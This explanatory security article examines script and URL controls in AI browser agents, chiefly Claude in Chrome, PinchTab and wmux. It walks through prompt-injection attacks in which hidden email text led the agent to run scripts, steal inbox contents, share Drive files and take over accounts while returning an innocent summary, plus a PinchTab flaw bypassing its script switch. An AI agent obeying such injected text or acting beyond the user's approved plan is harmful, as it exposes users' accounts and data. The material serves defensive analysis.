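# Script execution and URL-scheme checks in browser tools for AI agents

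## How browsers restrict scripts and URLs, and what changes when an agent is in control

A browser tool for an AI agent lets a language model use a web browser on a person's behalf. The model receives a page as text or a screenshot and writes a command, which another program carries out in the browser. The available commands make up the agent-facing browser API, and they typically let the model open an address, click, type, read the page and run a script. Some of these tools are browser extensions, such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, and others are whole browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet. Developers can also use a library to build their own agent. People use these agents to sort email, book travel, fill in forms and test websites, often in a browser where they are already logged in to their accounts.

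The two commands that matter most for security are running a script and opening a URL. Running a script gives the agent the powers of the page's own code. Opening a URL can load a website, but it can also open a file on disk or start another program. Browsers' rules for both developed over about thirty years to deal with a person at the keyboard and strangers' code in the page, and an agent is neither of these.

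### Origins and the same-origin policy

A browser separates sites' data by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port. A webmail site at `https://mail.example` and a shop at `https://shop.example` have different origins. The http and https versions of one site also have different origins, as does the same host on two ports. The path is not part of the origin, so every page of the webmail site has the same one.

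Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin may not read content from another. If the shop embeds the webmail site in a frame, the user may see the inbox there, but the shop's script cannot read it. The shop's script may also send a request to the mail server, but the browser withholds the reply from the script unless the server has opted in to sharing it.

So the policy mainly limits reading, and sites need other defences to stop strangers from sending requests in a user's name. The SameSite cookie setting keeps the login cookie off many requests that another site starts. Sites can also put a secret token in their own forms. A stranger's page cannot read the token and so cannot send it back.

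All of this protects one site from another. None of it protects a site from a script that runs inside the site's own pages.

### What a script can do in a logged-in page

A page-context script is JavaScript that runs inside an open page with that page's access to content, storage and logged-in requests. On a webmail site where the user has logged in, the script can read every message on the screen and any data the page holds but doesn't display, including secret form tokens. It can also read the site's local storage, where many web applications keep access keys, and its cookies, except those marked HttpOnly. Careful sites put that mark on the cookie that identifies the login session.

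The HttpOnly exception offers limited protection, because the browser still attaches the session cookie to requests that the script sends to the same site. The script can therefore fetch and read the rest of the inbox and send a message, and these requests look like the page's normal traffic to the mail server. The actions it can't take are mostly those for which the site requires fresh proof of identity, such as retyping the password or touching a hardware key.

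Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an attacker's script run with the access of a site the victim uses. The attacker ordinarily has to find a mistake in the site first, but a script command in an agent-facing browser API gives the same access even if the site has no mistakes.

A script command makes a hijacked agent more dangerous, although an agent with only a mouse and a keyboard can already do harm by sending email. Clicking happens one step at a time, on screen, and is limited to what the site's interface offers. A person asked to approve a click on "Send" also knows what they are approving. A script can perform forty steps in one command and use data that never appears on the screen, and few users could tell from the code what it was about to do.

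### What each URL scheme opens

The part of a URL before the first colon, usually https, is its scheme. The scheme determines how the browser handles the rest of the URL.

| Scheme | What it opens | With whose access |
|---|---|---|
| http, https | A page from a server on the internet, on a private network or on the user's own machine | The page's script gets that server's origin; the browser sends the user's cookies for that host |
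| file | A file or folder on disk or, on Windows, on a network share | The browser reads it with the user's operating-system account |
| data | A document written out in full inside the URL | An origin that matches no site, so the document's script can read no site's data |
| javascript | No new page: the rest of the URL runs as a script in the page already open | Everything the open page can reach |
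| about | A blank page, or in some browsers a page of the browser's own settings | A blank page usually takes the origin of the page that created it; settings pages have privileges of their own |
| blob | Data that a page has built and left in the browser's memory | The origin of the page that built it |
| view-source | The source text of whatever URL follows it, which can be a file URL | The user's cookies or the user's files, as for the inner URL; the text appears on screen but does not run |
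| mailto, tel and other operating-system handlers | Another installed program, with the URL as its input | That program's access, often everything the user's account can reach |

The view-source row shows why a list of forbidden schemes is a weak check. A check that refuses every URL beginning with "file" still accepts the same URL with "view-source:" in front of it. A scheme allowlist avoids this problem because it refuses every scheme that isn't on the list.

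It has a different limit, shown in the top row. A newspaper's website, a home router's settings page and a program listening for requests on the user's own laptop can all use http. An outsider cannot reach the router or the laptop directly, but a browser on the home network can. Making a program send requests to such addresses is called server-side request forgery (SSRF), and checking the scheme alone will not catch it.

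### Protections built for people

Browser makers did think about dangerous URLs and pasted scripts, and they added protections at the places where a person would run into them.

Browsers do not let a web page open a file URL. When someone clicks such a link on an https page in Chrome or Edge, the only result is an error message in the developer console, according to *Restrictions on File Urls* (2026) by Eric Lawrence, who has worked on browsers at both Microsoft and Google. One reason for the restriction is that a file URL on Windows can point to a remote machine. Windows will try to sign in there automatically, which can give whoever runs that machine the user's name and a hash of the password. Security researchers have discussed this leak in public since 1997. Another reason is that a local file may open in another program in an unexpected way. Browsers also refuse to embed local images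 or scripts in a web page, because the page might then be able to detect which files the user has.

Browsers also restrict local files once they are open. Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome and Edge, treats each file URL as a separate origin. Lawrence tested this with a page on disk that tried to load three text files, one in the same folder, one in a subfolder and one elsewhere. The page tried to show each file in a frame and to read it from a script by two methods. Chromium and Firefox displayed all three frames but blocked every attempt to read the files. However, a launch option relaxes this separation for pages on disk, and an old Chromium bug lets any HTML file opened from disk read or overwrite what other such files have put in local storage.

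The two remaining protections guard against self-XSS, in which a scammer persuades a person to run hostile code on their own account. When someone pastes text that begins with "javascript:" into the address bar, the major browsers strip that prefix so the rest doesn't run. The first time someone pastes code into the developer console, Chrome and Firefox show a warning and block the paste until the user types a phrase to allow it.

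### What changes under the Chrome DevTools Protocol

These protections all depend on where a request comes from, and software that acts for the user can change that. Browser extensions were doing so well before agents. Lawrence describes one called Enable Local File Links, which cancels clicks on file links and opens the files from its own background page instead. This worked because the extension had permission to open the files and the web page did not. Since late 2023, Chrome has let an extension open file URLs only if the user has ticked a box allowing it in the extension's settings.

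Many agent tools use a more powerful route, the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), which lets external programs control Chromium browsers. Chrome's own developer tools also use it, as do testing libraries such as Puppeteer and Playwright, and agent tools often build on those libraries. Many agent tools then offer CDP commands to the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to language models. To issue a CDP command, a program connects to the browser and sends a message that names a method and its inputs. `Page.navigate` takes a URL, and `Runtime.evaluate` takes a string of JavaScript and runs it in the open page. Other methods press keys, take screenshots and list cookies.

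Set against the protections above, the effect is uneven:

- The console warning disappears. `Runtime.evaluate` does the console's job without the console window, so there is no paste to interrupt.
- The address bar's stripping of "javascript:" disappears too, since the URL never passes through the address bar. What happens to it next depends on the browser and on the tool.
- The block on file URLs survives in part. A URL that arrives through `Page.navigate` counts as the user's own choice, much as if somebody had typed it, and the file opens. If the agent clicks a file link on a web page, or runs a script there that tries to move to a file, the page has started the navigation and the browser refuses as before.
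- The HttpOnly mark hides a cookie from scripts in the page. It does not hide it from CDP, whose cookie methods return the marked ones as well.

The same-origin policy still applies to scripts, so a script that the agent runs in the shop's page cannot read the inbox. But the policy doesn't restrict the agent itself, which can read the inbox, then open the shop and type in what it read, as a person could. In Lawrence's test, the frames with the text files appeared on the screen, so an agent that works from screenshots could read them.

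*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, treats each of the usual tools (fetching pages, reading files, looking through the history, making web requests, working with page content) as a path along which data moves from one zone of trust to another. On this account, data from every site mixes in the model's context, and the browser has no rule for what happens there.

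An agent's access also depends on its browser profile. In the user's daily profile, it can misuse any account the user is already logged in to, whereas a fresh profile gives it no accounts to misuse until somebody logs in.

### Prompt injection, from page text to tool call

So far the agent has done only what its user wanted. Prompt injection happens when the model follows text in the content the agent reads as if it were the user's instruction. A harmless example shows how this works.

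Suppose a user asks an agent for the opening hours of the town library. The agent calls its read command on the library's home page, and the browser returns the page's text. The text includes the opening hours and, in pale type at the bottom of the page, a request addressed to AI assistants to visit the library's events page as well. The program around the model adds all of this text to the model's input, after the developer's instructions and the user's question. The model then outputs a call to the open command with the address of the events page. The program passes the address to the browser over CDP, and the events page loads.

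Opening the events page did no harm, but the user never asked for it, and nothing in the browser records where the request came from. The call has the same form as one the user wanted. If the sentence had asked for something worse and the model had complied, the call could have requested a file on disk or used the script command in a logged-in page.

Models are vulnerable to this because they receive instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, the small units into which they split text, as Chrome for Developers (2026) explains in guidance for people who build browser agents. Some models have training or extra layers that resist injected instructions, but these defences are probabilistic, and Chrome for Developers concludes that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself. It also warns that hostile text can appear on a trustworthy page, for example in a user's comment. Anthropic,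 in a post on the defences of its Chrome extension, says such text can also appear in embedded documents and advertisements, and includes navigating to URLs among the actions an attacker can exploit.

### How often the attacks succeed

The best published numbers on browser agents come from the laboratories that build them. Anthropic's *System Card* for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes a test on 110 browser environments that were not in the models' training. Professional red teamers, who are paid to test systems by attacking them, developed the injections against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then ran the same attacks against newer models, with ten attempts per environment. Each environment placed the attack where the model was sure to encounter it, and a program checked whether it had worked. The models ran inside Claude Cowork, one of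 Anthropic's agent products.

| Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Environments with at least one success, safeguards off | Successful attempts, auto mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Auto mode uses probes to inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and a classifier to block tool calls that look dangerous. Cowork always runs the probes, so the "safeguards off" columns don't describe a real product. They show what the model does on its own, though Anthropic's filters for cybersecurity and biology sometimes pass a session to an older model, and 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 happened in such sessions.

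A zero here means that a fixed set of attacks, built against an older model, failed. A coding test in the same document shows how much the attacker matters. Anthropic reports two runs against Fable 5.1 on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. An automated attacker made by the testing company Gray Swan succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. A stronger version, trained longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87%, about six times the rate against the same defence. With the probes on, it still succeeded in 12.80%. The stronger attacker's successes all came through the older fallback model, and both attackers had trained on the scenarios they were tested on, which real attackers can rarely do. Coding is also a different setting from browsing.

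A separate benchmark from Gray Swan, built with partners including the British and American government AI institutes, uses 1,804 attacks selected from public competitions. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts has a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 on this benchmark. The chance rises to 4.1% on tasks where the model uses a graphical interface, the part of the benchmark closest to browsing. For most models from other companies, the overall rate was between 24% and 53%.

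OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections (those that arrive in third-party content), up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The test covered indirect injection in general rather than browsing alone. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist such attacks.

These figures go out of date quickly. In an earlier test with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The Decoder later reported a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but with safeguards off, the same model failed in seven of the 110 environments in the table. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the September figures are one release old. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos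 5.2* (2026) shows that the new model's system card has its own prompt-injection section.

I think they are good news but not a guarantee. An attacker doesn't have to pick a victim. Anthropic points out that one email can be sent to a thousand inboxes and reach an agent in each. If a text works once in a thousand readings and ten thousand agents read it, about ten of them will act on it. What those ten can do depends on the commands they have.

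Google and OpenAI do not expect training to eliminate prompt injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Google calls a model that reads untrusted web content inherently vulnerable to indirect injection, and has added a separate model that vets each action before it reaches the browser. The second model makes a successful attack less likely, but it is also probabilistic. Chrome for Developers therefore recommends adding deterministic guardrails, such as limiting the agent to origins that the task needs and asking the user to confirm actions. A rule in ordinary code gives the same result for the same URL, regardless of what the model has read.

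### Two questions for every case

In an ordinary browser, scripts come from the site, from extensions the user has installed, and from a user who opens the console. The user decides which URL opens, or a page does, within the browser's limits on URL schemes. When an agent controls the browser, whoever wrote the text the model has just read may be able to run scripts and decide which URLs open, unless code between the model and the browser restricts this.

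A script gate decides whether a given piece of script may run, based on a setting, a policy or user approval. A navigation check decides whether the agent's browser may open or stay on a given address. A developer needs both because an open command that accepts javascript URLs runs scripts even when the script command is off, and when the script command is on, a script can move the page to a new address without calling the open command.

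## Claude in Chrome: a script tool that runs in logged-in pages

Anthropic opened a beta of its Claude in Chrome extension to all paying subscribers on December 18, 2025, and the extension is now generally available on every paid plan. Within ten days of the beta's opening, two security firms had reported ways to take control of the extension. One attack used only an email and a script tool that worked as designed.

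### The extension and its developer tools

Zenity's *Claude in Chrome*, a threat analysis from one of those firms, describes four parts of the extension. A service worker, a background script that runs outside any page, keeps track of the task and directs the agent. Content scripts, which the extension inserts into web pages, read the page and act on it. The user types requests and watches progress in a side panel. A connection to Anthropic's servers carries page content to the model and returns the next action. This repeats until the task is done.

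*Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)*, by the developer sshh12 (2026), counts 21 tools in the extension's source code. Most do what a person does with a browser. The mouse and keyboard tool works over CDP, and `navigate` opens a URL after checking the domain's safety category with an Anthropic server. The extension blocks some categories and prompts the user every time for one other.

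Three more tools do the work of a browser's developer panel, so that a programmer can ask Claude why a page is broken and let it investigate:

- `javascript_tool` takes a piece of JavaScript, runs it in the open page and returns the result.
- `read_network_requests` lists the requests that a tab has made. It omits headers and message bodies, but Zenity warns that the list can still expose login tokens and session identifiers, which some sites put in the URL itself.
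- `read_console_messages` returns whatever the page's code has written to the developer console. Programmers often write there on the assumption that only they will look.

The two reading tools can leak secrets to a hijacked agent. The script tool also lets the agent act as the user, because the extension always shares the browser's logins. Zenity found no setting that prevents this sharing.

### Why this amounts to XSS on every site

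An ordinary XSS flaw is limited to one site. A script that exploits a flaw in a shop's site cannot read the victim's email, and the attack stops working once the shop fixes the flaw.

A script run with `javascript_tool` has the origin of the page the agent has open. The agent can run one script in a webmail site, then open a shop and run the next script with the shop's origin. Whoever directs the agent can therefore choose the origin by choosing the page. A script in the webmail page can also send what it finds to any server, since the same-origin policy mainly limits reading data from other origins.

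Security researchers call this kind of access universal XSS, and Zenity applies the term to `javascript_tool` in a second post, also titled *Claude in Chrome*. The term usually refers to a bug in a browser or an extension. Here the access is a feature, so no site can repair it, and protection depends on how the extension controls who can use the tool.

### What one email reached

The second post reports a demonstration in which Zenity sent a test inbox an email that looked like a friendly invitation to coffee but contained hidden text addressed to the model. When the user asked Claude to summarise the latest emails, Claude read this one and ran the script that the hidden text requested. The first script only opened a pop-up box, the customary harmless proof that a script has run. Later versions did much more, and the model's own refusals did not stop them.

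| Step | What the researchers obtained | Access that made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Running a script | Code of their choice in the user's open page | `javascript_tool`, which ran without domain approval |
| Reading the inbox | The text of the user's messages, sent to the researchers' server | The user's Gmail session, since the browser attached the login cookies to the script's requests |
| Sharing Drive files | Permission for an outside account to edit every file | The user's Google Drive session and, in "ask before acting" mode, an approved plan that listed Drive |
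| Taking over Slack | A logged-in session | The inbox, where Slack sends its sign-in code |
| Taking over X | A new password and a logged-in session | The inbox, where X sends its password-reset code |
| Taking over Claude.ai | A logged-in session | The inbox, where Anthropic sends a sign-in link, and a script on the Claude.ai login page |

Claude then delivered the summary, so the user had no obvious reason to suspect anything. The outside account can still open the Drive files after the attack, even if the user changes the Google password.

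The last three rows depend on the mailbox. An emailed code is meant to confirm the user's identity again, but the attacker's script is already reading the inbox where it arrives. Zenity's *Account Takeover via Claude in Chrome* concludes that any service with email-based sign-in is vulnerable in the same way. That is a little too broad, since a service that also requires an authenticator app code or a hardware key would block someone who had only the email, though many services require neither.

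Zenity considers the Claude.ai account the most damaging of the three. Whoever controls it has access to the user's past chats, uploaded files and connectors, which are standing permissions for Claude to use services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub.

The posts show that the full chain can work. They don't give a success rate or name the model that read the email, so their result can't be compared with Anthropic's percentages. Zenity points out that the text could have been in a shared document, an advertisement or a comment under a video instead of an email.

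### What the user approved in "ask before acting" mode

At the time, the extension had two modes. In "act without asking", Claude worked without interruptions, and in "ask before acting", it first proposed a plan for the user to approve. Zenity reports that the email triggered the script in both modes.

Claude submits the plan through the `update_plan` tool. According to sshh12, a plan lists domains and describes the approach in three to seven items. Once the user accepts the plan, Claude may work on those domains without asking again.

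The domain list offers more protection than the description, because ordinary code can compare a domain with a list but can't decide whether a particular click belongs to "summarise the page". The description therefore informs the user but doesn't restrict Claude. Even the domain list failed in a test that Zenity describes in the threat analysis. A user asked for a summary of a page and received a simple plan for one, but Claude also visited Wikipedia, which the plan did not mention. There was no attacker and the visit did no harm, but the extension let Claude open a site that the user had not approved.

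Zenity found that `javascript_tool` ran without needing domain approval through the plan. sshh12's notes suggest a possible reason. The extension sorts actions into permission types, including navigating, reading a page, clicking, typing and uploading an image, but the notes list no type for running a script. They also describe a check that the tab is still on the expected domain before Claude clicks or types, but don't include scripts among the actions it covers. This is weak evidence, because the notes are one person's reading of one version and the list of types omits some other tools as well.

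Hand (2026), in *How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension*, got a somewhat different result that March. Hand, who works at the security firm Origin, sent commands to the extension from another program on the same computer. The first time Hand tried `javascript_tool` on a new site, the extension asked whether Claude could act there. After Hand agreed, every tool worked on that site, including the script tool. Hand may have seen a prompt when Zenity did not because Hand used a different route or because the extension had changed since December. Neither Hand nor Zenity describes a prompt about the script itself. In the version Hand tested, a user who let Claude take a screenshot of a webmail site also let it run any code there.

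The plan was also weak because Claude writes it, possibly after reading hostile text. In the Drive step, the hidden text led Claude to call `update_plan` with Drive's domain on the list. The result looked like a reasonable plan to read emails and help with Drive, and the user approved it. The approval box showed what Claude intended to do but did not show that the idea had come from an email.

An attentive user might have wondered why summarizing emails required Drive. But people who approve plans all day stop asking such questions, and Zenity warns that this fatigue may tempt them to turn approvals off. It would be safer to set the domain list from the user's request before the agent reads anything, and to label any later additions as made after the agent read outside content.

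### Code that loads more code

Having the extension display every script and wait for approval would not have helped much, because JavaScript lets a script import a package of ready-made code from another server while it runs. Web developers do this constantly, often from free public hosts.

Zenity set up a package host with a name similar to that of a well-known host and published packages there under familiar names. The script that Claude ran appeared to import one of these packages for a small routine job. The package returned a correct result and also carried out the attack.

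A reviewer of that script would have seen only an import and a harmless-looking call, because the dangerous code reached the browser after the decision to run the script. Downloading and inspecting the package first isn't reliable, because a server can send one version to the inspector and another to the browser. The output doesn't reveal the problem either, since a harmless package would have returned the same thing.

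This problem affects any reviewer, whether the model, a second model that vets actions or a person who knows JavaScript well. It also affects approval tied to a script's exact code, since an import line can stay the same while the code it loads changes. A script gate that relies on review therefore has to refuse scripts that load more code, or run them without network access. Leaving script execution off by default, as some other browser tools do, is simpler.

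### The reports and Anthropic's response

Zenity reported the findings through HackerOne, a platform that passes researchers' reports to companies. The first report, on December 27, 2025, covered prompt injection leading to universal XSS. It was closed on January 27, 2026 as "informative", a label for reports that are useful but don't need an immediate fix. The second, on January 12, covered account takeover. HackerOne closed it the next day as a duplicate of the first, and on January 27 Anthropic said it was ineligible for the company's Vulnerability Disclosure Program.

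In its 2026 account of the attack, Zenity wrote that the risks and vulnerabilities "persist to this day". SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described the findings as unpatched. Zenity doesn't say which version of the extension it last tested.

Zenity itself attributes the problem to an architectural tension between powerful browser tools and untrusted content, not to a single bug. That makes the "informative" label easier to understand, since there was no faulty line of code to correct. Anthropic could still have made changes, such as requiring approval for each script or making the tool available only to people who asked for it.

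In November 2025, a month before the first report, Anthropic wrote that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection and that even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk. It has tried to make hijacking rare and to stop hijacked actions before they run. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains how training, probes and a classifier help do this in the extension. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library used to train later models. If a probe detects a likely injection, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. The classifier compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request and blocks the action if the two don't match.

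The classifier was added after Zenity's reports and is the layer most directly relevant to them. A user who asks for an email summary has not asked to change sharing settings in Drive.

The same Anthropic post reports how often attacks devised by professional red teamers succeeded, counting only those that reached the model. Against Claude Opus 4.5, which was new when Zenity made its first report, 17.6% succeeded with no extra safeguards and 16.7% with the strongest safeguards of November 2025. Against Opus 5 with no extra safeguards, 3.8% succeeded. With the current probes and classifier, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic rates as low in severity.

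The 16.7% is far above the 1.4% that Anthropic published for the same model in November 2025. The tests differ in several ways, and the newer one uses stronger attacks. A user who relied on the lower number in December 2025 would have badly underestimated the risk from a skilled attacker.

### How the extension behaves now

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes:

| Mode | What happens before Claude acts |
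|---|---|
| Manually approve (formerly "ask before acting") | Claude asks the user |
| Automatically approve | An automatic check reviews each action, blocks those it considers unsafe and sometimes asks the user |
| Skip all approvals (formerly "act without asking") | Nothing checks the action automatically, and Claude doesn't pause to ask |

Manual approval works differently in the two versions of the side panel. The classic panel still begins with a plan. According to the guide, Claude will use only the websites in the plan and will ask before departing from it, but the extension fell short of this in Zenity's Wikipedia test. The newer panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork and has no plan, so hostile text can't add a domain to one. Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. Allowing everything on a website still gives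 Claude a very broad permission.

Automatic approval is the default in the newer panel. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking at every step.

Some actions need the user's explicit permission in every mode, including granting authorizations and entering sensitive information into a website. Anthropic prohibits others entirely, such as making purchases and following instructions from emails or web content. Running a script is on neither list, and the guide mentions no setting that switches `javascript_tool` off. A script call should go through the automatic check, because the guide says the check covers every action in that mode. But if a script imports its harmful part from another server, the check has the difficulty described above. The guide doesn't explain how the check treats such imports.

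Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns users that "the risk is not zero" and that a successful attack could extract their data. It reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests that combine known techniques. It also recommends a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. Of the page's advice, this would have helped most against Zenity's attack, provided the user counted the mailbox as sensitive. A hijacked agent in a profile without the mailbox could not have read the codes for Slack or X.

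Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension on work accounts with sensitive company data. This is hard to reconcile with its general availability announcement, which recommends using the extension with existing logins on internal dashboards and vendor portals. Companies can use an allowlist to limit Claude to sites that an administrator has approved, but if the list includes the company's webmail, a script could still run there.

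### Other callers that could reach the same tools

A prompt injection arrives as page text, so it has to get past the model's training. Researchers also found ways for other software to send instructions directly to the extension.

The security firm Koi reported the first of these, which it named ShadowPrompt, on December 26, 2025. The extension accepted prompts from any page on a subdomain of claude.ai, as part of a demonstration for new users. One subdomain hosted a CAPTCHA component from Arkose Labs, and an old version of that component had an XSS flaw. As a result, any website could submit a prompt as soon as a user visited it, and Claude treated the prompt as the user's own. Anthropic confirmed the report within a day. On January 15, 2026, it released a fix that makes the extension accept messages only from the exact origin `https://claude.ai`, and Koi advises users to run version 1.0.41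 or later. Arkose Labs repaired its component in February. Koi praised Anthropic's response, which was quick partly because there was a definite bug to fix.

The exact-origin check still left a gap, because an origin identifies the page where a script is running but not who put the script there, and other browser extensions can run scripts in claude.ai pages. The security firm LayerX built an extension with no special permissions that used this gap to command Claude. The extension got past confirmation requests by repeatedly sending a general "yes", and it relabeled a sharing button so that Claude mistook it for something harmless.

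LayerX reported the problem on April 27, 2026, and Anthropic replied the next day that the report was a duplicate and that a fix was coming. Version 1.0.70, released on May 6, added approval steps. CyberScoop reported that these steps made the attack harder, but the LayerX researcher could still take over the agent in some scenarios, such as when the user had turned approvals off. LayerX recommends tying each approval to one specific action and letting it work only once.

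Anthropic then limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in July. Another firm, Manifold Security, found that version 1.0.80 would start these tasks in response to a click faked by another extension. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but with approvals off, the task ran without a prompt. The Hacker News confirmed the flaw in the extension's code and found no patch as of July 14. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) covered research in which one extension could hijack AI features in Chrome, Comet, Edge and Opera Neon, as well as Claude.

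Hand, at Origin, found the third route, which starts from a program on the user's computer. Programs such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use the extension's tools through a local channel. The channel did not check which program was calling, so any program running under the user's account could send the extension a script. The extension's site permissions still applied, but they were stored in an unsigned file that the same program could edit. Hand added a site to the file, restarted the browser and ran a script on that site without any prompt.

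Anthropic closed this report because the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. That is a fair reason to rank it below the email attack, since such code can do plenty of damage without Claude. Hand replies that human approval is the security boundary in this product and that the file made approval trivial to forge. Hand suggests requiring callers to present a token for each session and having the extension sign each permission it stores. Both would make forgery harder, but a genuine, signed permission for a site would still let every tool run there, including `javascript_tool`.

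## PinchTab and wmux: switching script execution off or filtering it

Two smaller tools have script controls that Anthropic's guide to Claude in Chrome doesn't mention. PinchTab turns script execution off by default, and only its operator, the person who runs the server, is meant to turn it on. wmux lets agents run scripts but refuses those that contain certain patterns. PinchTab's approach is stronger, although for three releases its switch didn't cover a command that could run code.

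### PinchTab's defaults

PinchTab is a standalone server that lets AI agents control a Chrome browser. An agent sends it HTTP requests to open a page, click, or read text. Its guide for operators, *Security*, treats who can reach the server separately from what they can do with it.

By default, the server accepts connections only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. Setup also creates a token, a secret string that every request must include. The local address alone isn't enough protection, because other programs on the machine and web pages open in a browser can connect to it.

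A caller with the token still can't do everything. Five groups of commands stay off until the operator changes the configuration:

- Evaluate runs JavaScript in the open page. Its setting is `security.allowEvaluate`.
- Macros start longer automated sequences.
- Screencasts stream the page's contents live.
- Downloads fetch files from the web and save them.
- Uploads can put local files into web pages.

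A caller who tries one of these gets an error message saying it is disabled in the configuration. OpenClaw, another agent tool, has a similar switch called `evaluateEnabled` for scripts.

PinchTab also restricts the agent to a list of allowed sites. The list initially contains only the user's own machine, which suits a developer testing a local website. An operator must add domains to give the agent access to the wider web, and a single asterisk admits every site. PinchTab scans page text for suspicious instructions and labels the text as untrusted before passing it on.

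The scan helps only if the scanner recognizes an attack, and the label helps only if the model heeds it. The script switch doesn't depend on either. With scripts off, the agent in Zenity's demonstration would have had no script tool to call after reading the email, although it could still have clicked and typed.

### The wait command that ran code

In PinchTab versions 0.8.3 to 0.8.5, a hijacked agent could have run a script even with script execution switched off. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, describes this flaw (CVE-2026-33622) in its entry *GHSA-w5pc-m664-r62v* (2026).

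Web pages load in stages, so an agent often has to wait before its next step. PinchTab's wait command can pause for a fixed time or until a certain element, text or address appears. It also accepts a condition written in JavaScript for cases the simpler options don't cover, such as waiting until a table has at least ten rows. PinchTab placed this condition in a small script and ran the script in the page repeatedly until the condition was true or time ran out.

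The evaluate command checked the setting first, but the wait command did not:

```
evaluate(code):
    if allowEvaluate is off: refuse
    run code in the page

wait(condition):
    if condition is code:
        repeat until true or out of time:
            run condition in the page      # no check of allowEvaluate
    else:
        wait for the element, text, address or time
```

The wait command evaluated a JavaScript expression as its condition and reported only whether it had come true, so it did not directly return page content such as the text of an inbox. This limit offered little protection, because the expression could also change the page and send requests. According to OSV, a caller could read or alter the page and act within any logged-in session that the tab could reach.

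The caller needed the API token, so a stranger on the internet could not use the flaw directly. OSV therefore classes it as a bypass of the operator's policy, not of authentication. The token requirement gives less protection with an agent than with ordinary server software, because the agent is an authorized caller and PinchTab's own command-line program uses the configured token automatically. If the agent has access to the wait command's code option, an attacker whose text takes over the model can have it send a wait command containing code, without stealing the token.

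GitHub scored the flaw 6.1 out of 10, or medium, under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). NVD's *CVE-2026-33622 Detail*, the US government's record, repeats that score without adding its own. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33622* (2026) lists 7.6, or high, under the older version 3.1. Both scores are based on an attacker who already has high privileges, which fits someone who must steal a token but not someone who can write text that the agent will read. The 6.1 is also based on an attacker who can't alter anything on other systems, which seems inconsistent with being able to act in logged-in sessions. For an agent that reads untrusted pages in a logged-in browser, 6.1 is probably too low.

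The fix applies the evaluate command's setting to code conditions too and leaves the harmless kinds of waiting available. When the advisory came out in late March 2026, the fix was in the project's development code but not in a release. In May, GitLab still listed no solution and marked every version from 0.8.3 onward as affected, but OSV lists 0.8.5 as the last affected version. An operator running a version later than 0.8.5 should check that it rejects code conditions when evaluation is off.

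### Guarding the ability instead of the command

PinchTab's developers had attached the check to the evaluate command, but an operator who turns off `allowEvaluate` expects to stop callers from running their own code at all. Browser tools tend to offer several other ways to run it. For example, a tool may let the caller run code by adding a script to every new page, replacing a page's HTML or opening a javascript URL.

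Sending all script execution through a single checkpoint is safer than adding the check to each command, because new commands get the check automatically and no one has to remember to add it.

When the setting is off, the checkpoint has to distinguish code that the tool's developers wrote from code that arrived in a request, because browser tools often still need to run short scripts of their own to find an element or read a page. PinchTab's wait command mixed the two by inserting the caller's text into its own script. A tool should pass a caller's text to its own scripts as data, such as a phrase to look for, and never as code.

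### Filtering scripts by their text

wmux is a desktop application that runs several coding agents side by side, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents control a browser through MCP tools. According to wmux, they can use a browser built into the application or a dedicated Chrome with its own profile, where the user can "sign in once and the logins stick". Scripts in that Chrome can therefore reach logged-in accounts, though not the ones in the user's everyday browser.

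PolicyLayer's *Wmux*, a catalogue entry checked in July 2026, lists 80 tools for wmux. PolicyLayer sells a gateway that controls such tools, so it has an interest in finding them dangerous, but it also reproduces wmux's own descriptions. According to wmux's description, quoted in PolicyLayer's *browser_evaluate*, the script tool blocks "dangerous patterns" by default to limit prompt injection. The patterns cover network requests made with fetch or XHR, cookies, storage, and the use of `eval` or `Function` to run text as code. A caller can skip the filter by adding `allowDangerous: true` to the request.

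In April 2026, wmux's README listed `browser_evaluate` only as "Execute JS". The October version lists a newer tool, `browser_repl`, which keeps its state between commands, but doesn't describe a filter for it. Neither version gives the filter's exact patterns, so the tool description is the best evidence of what the filter does.

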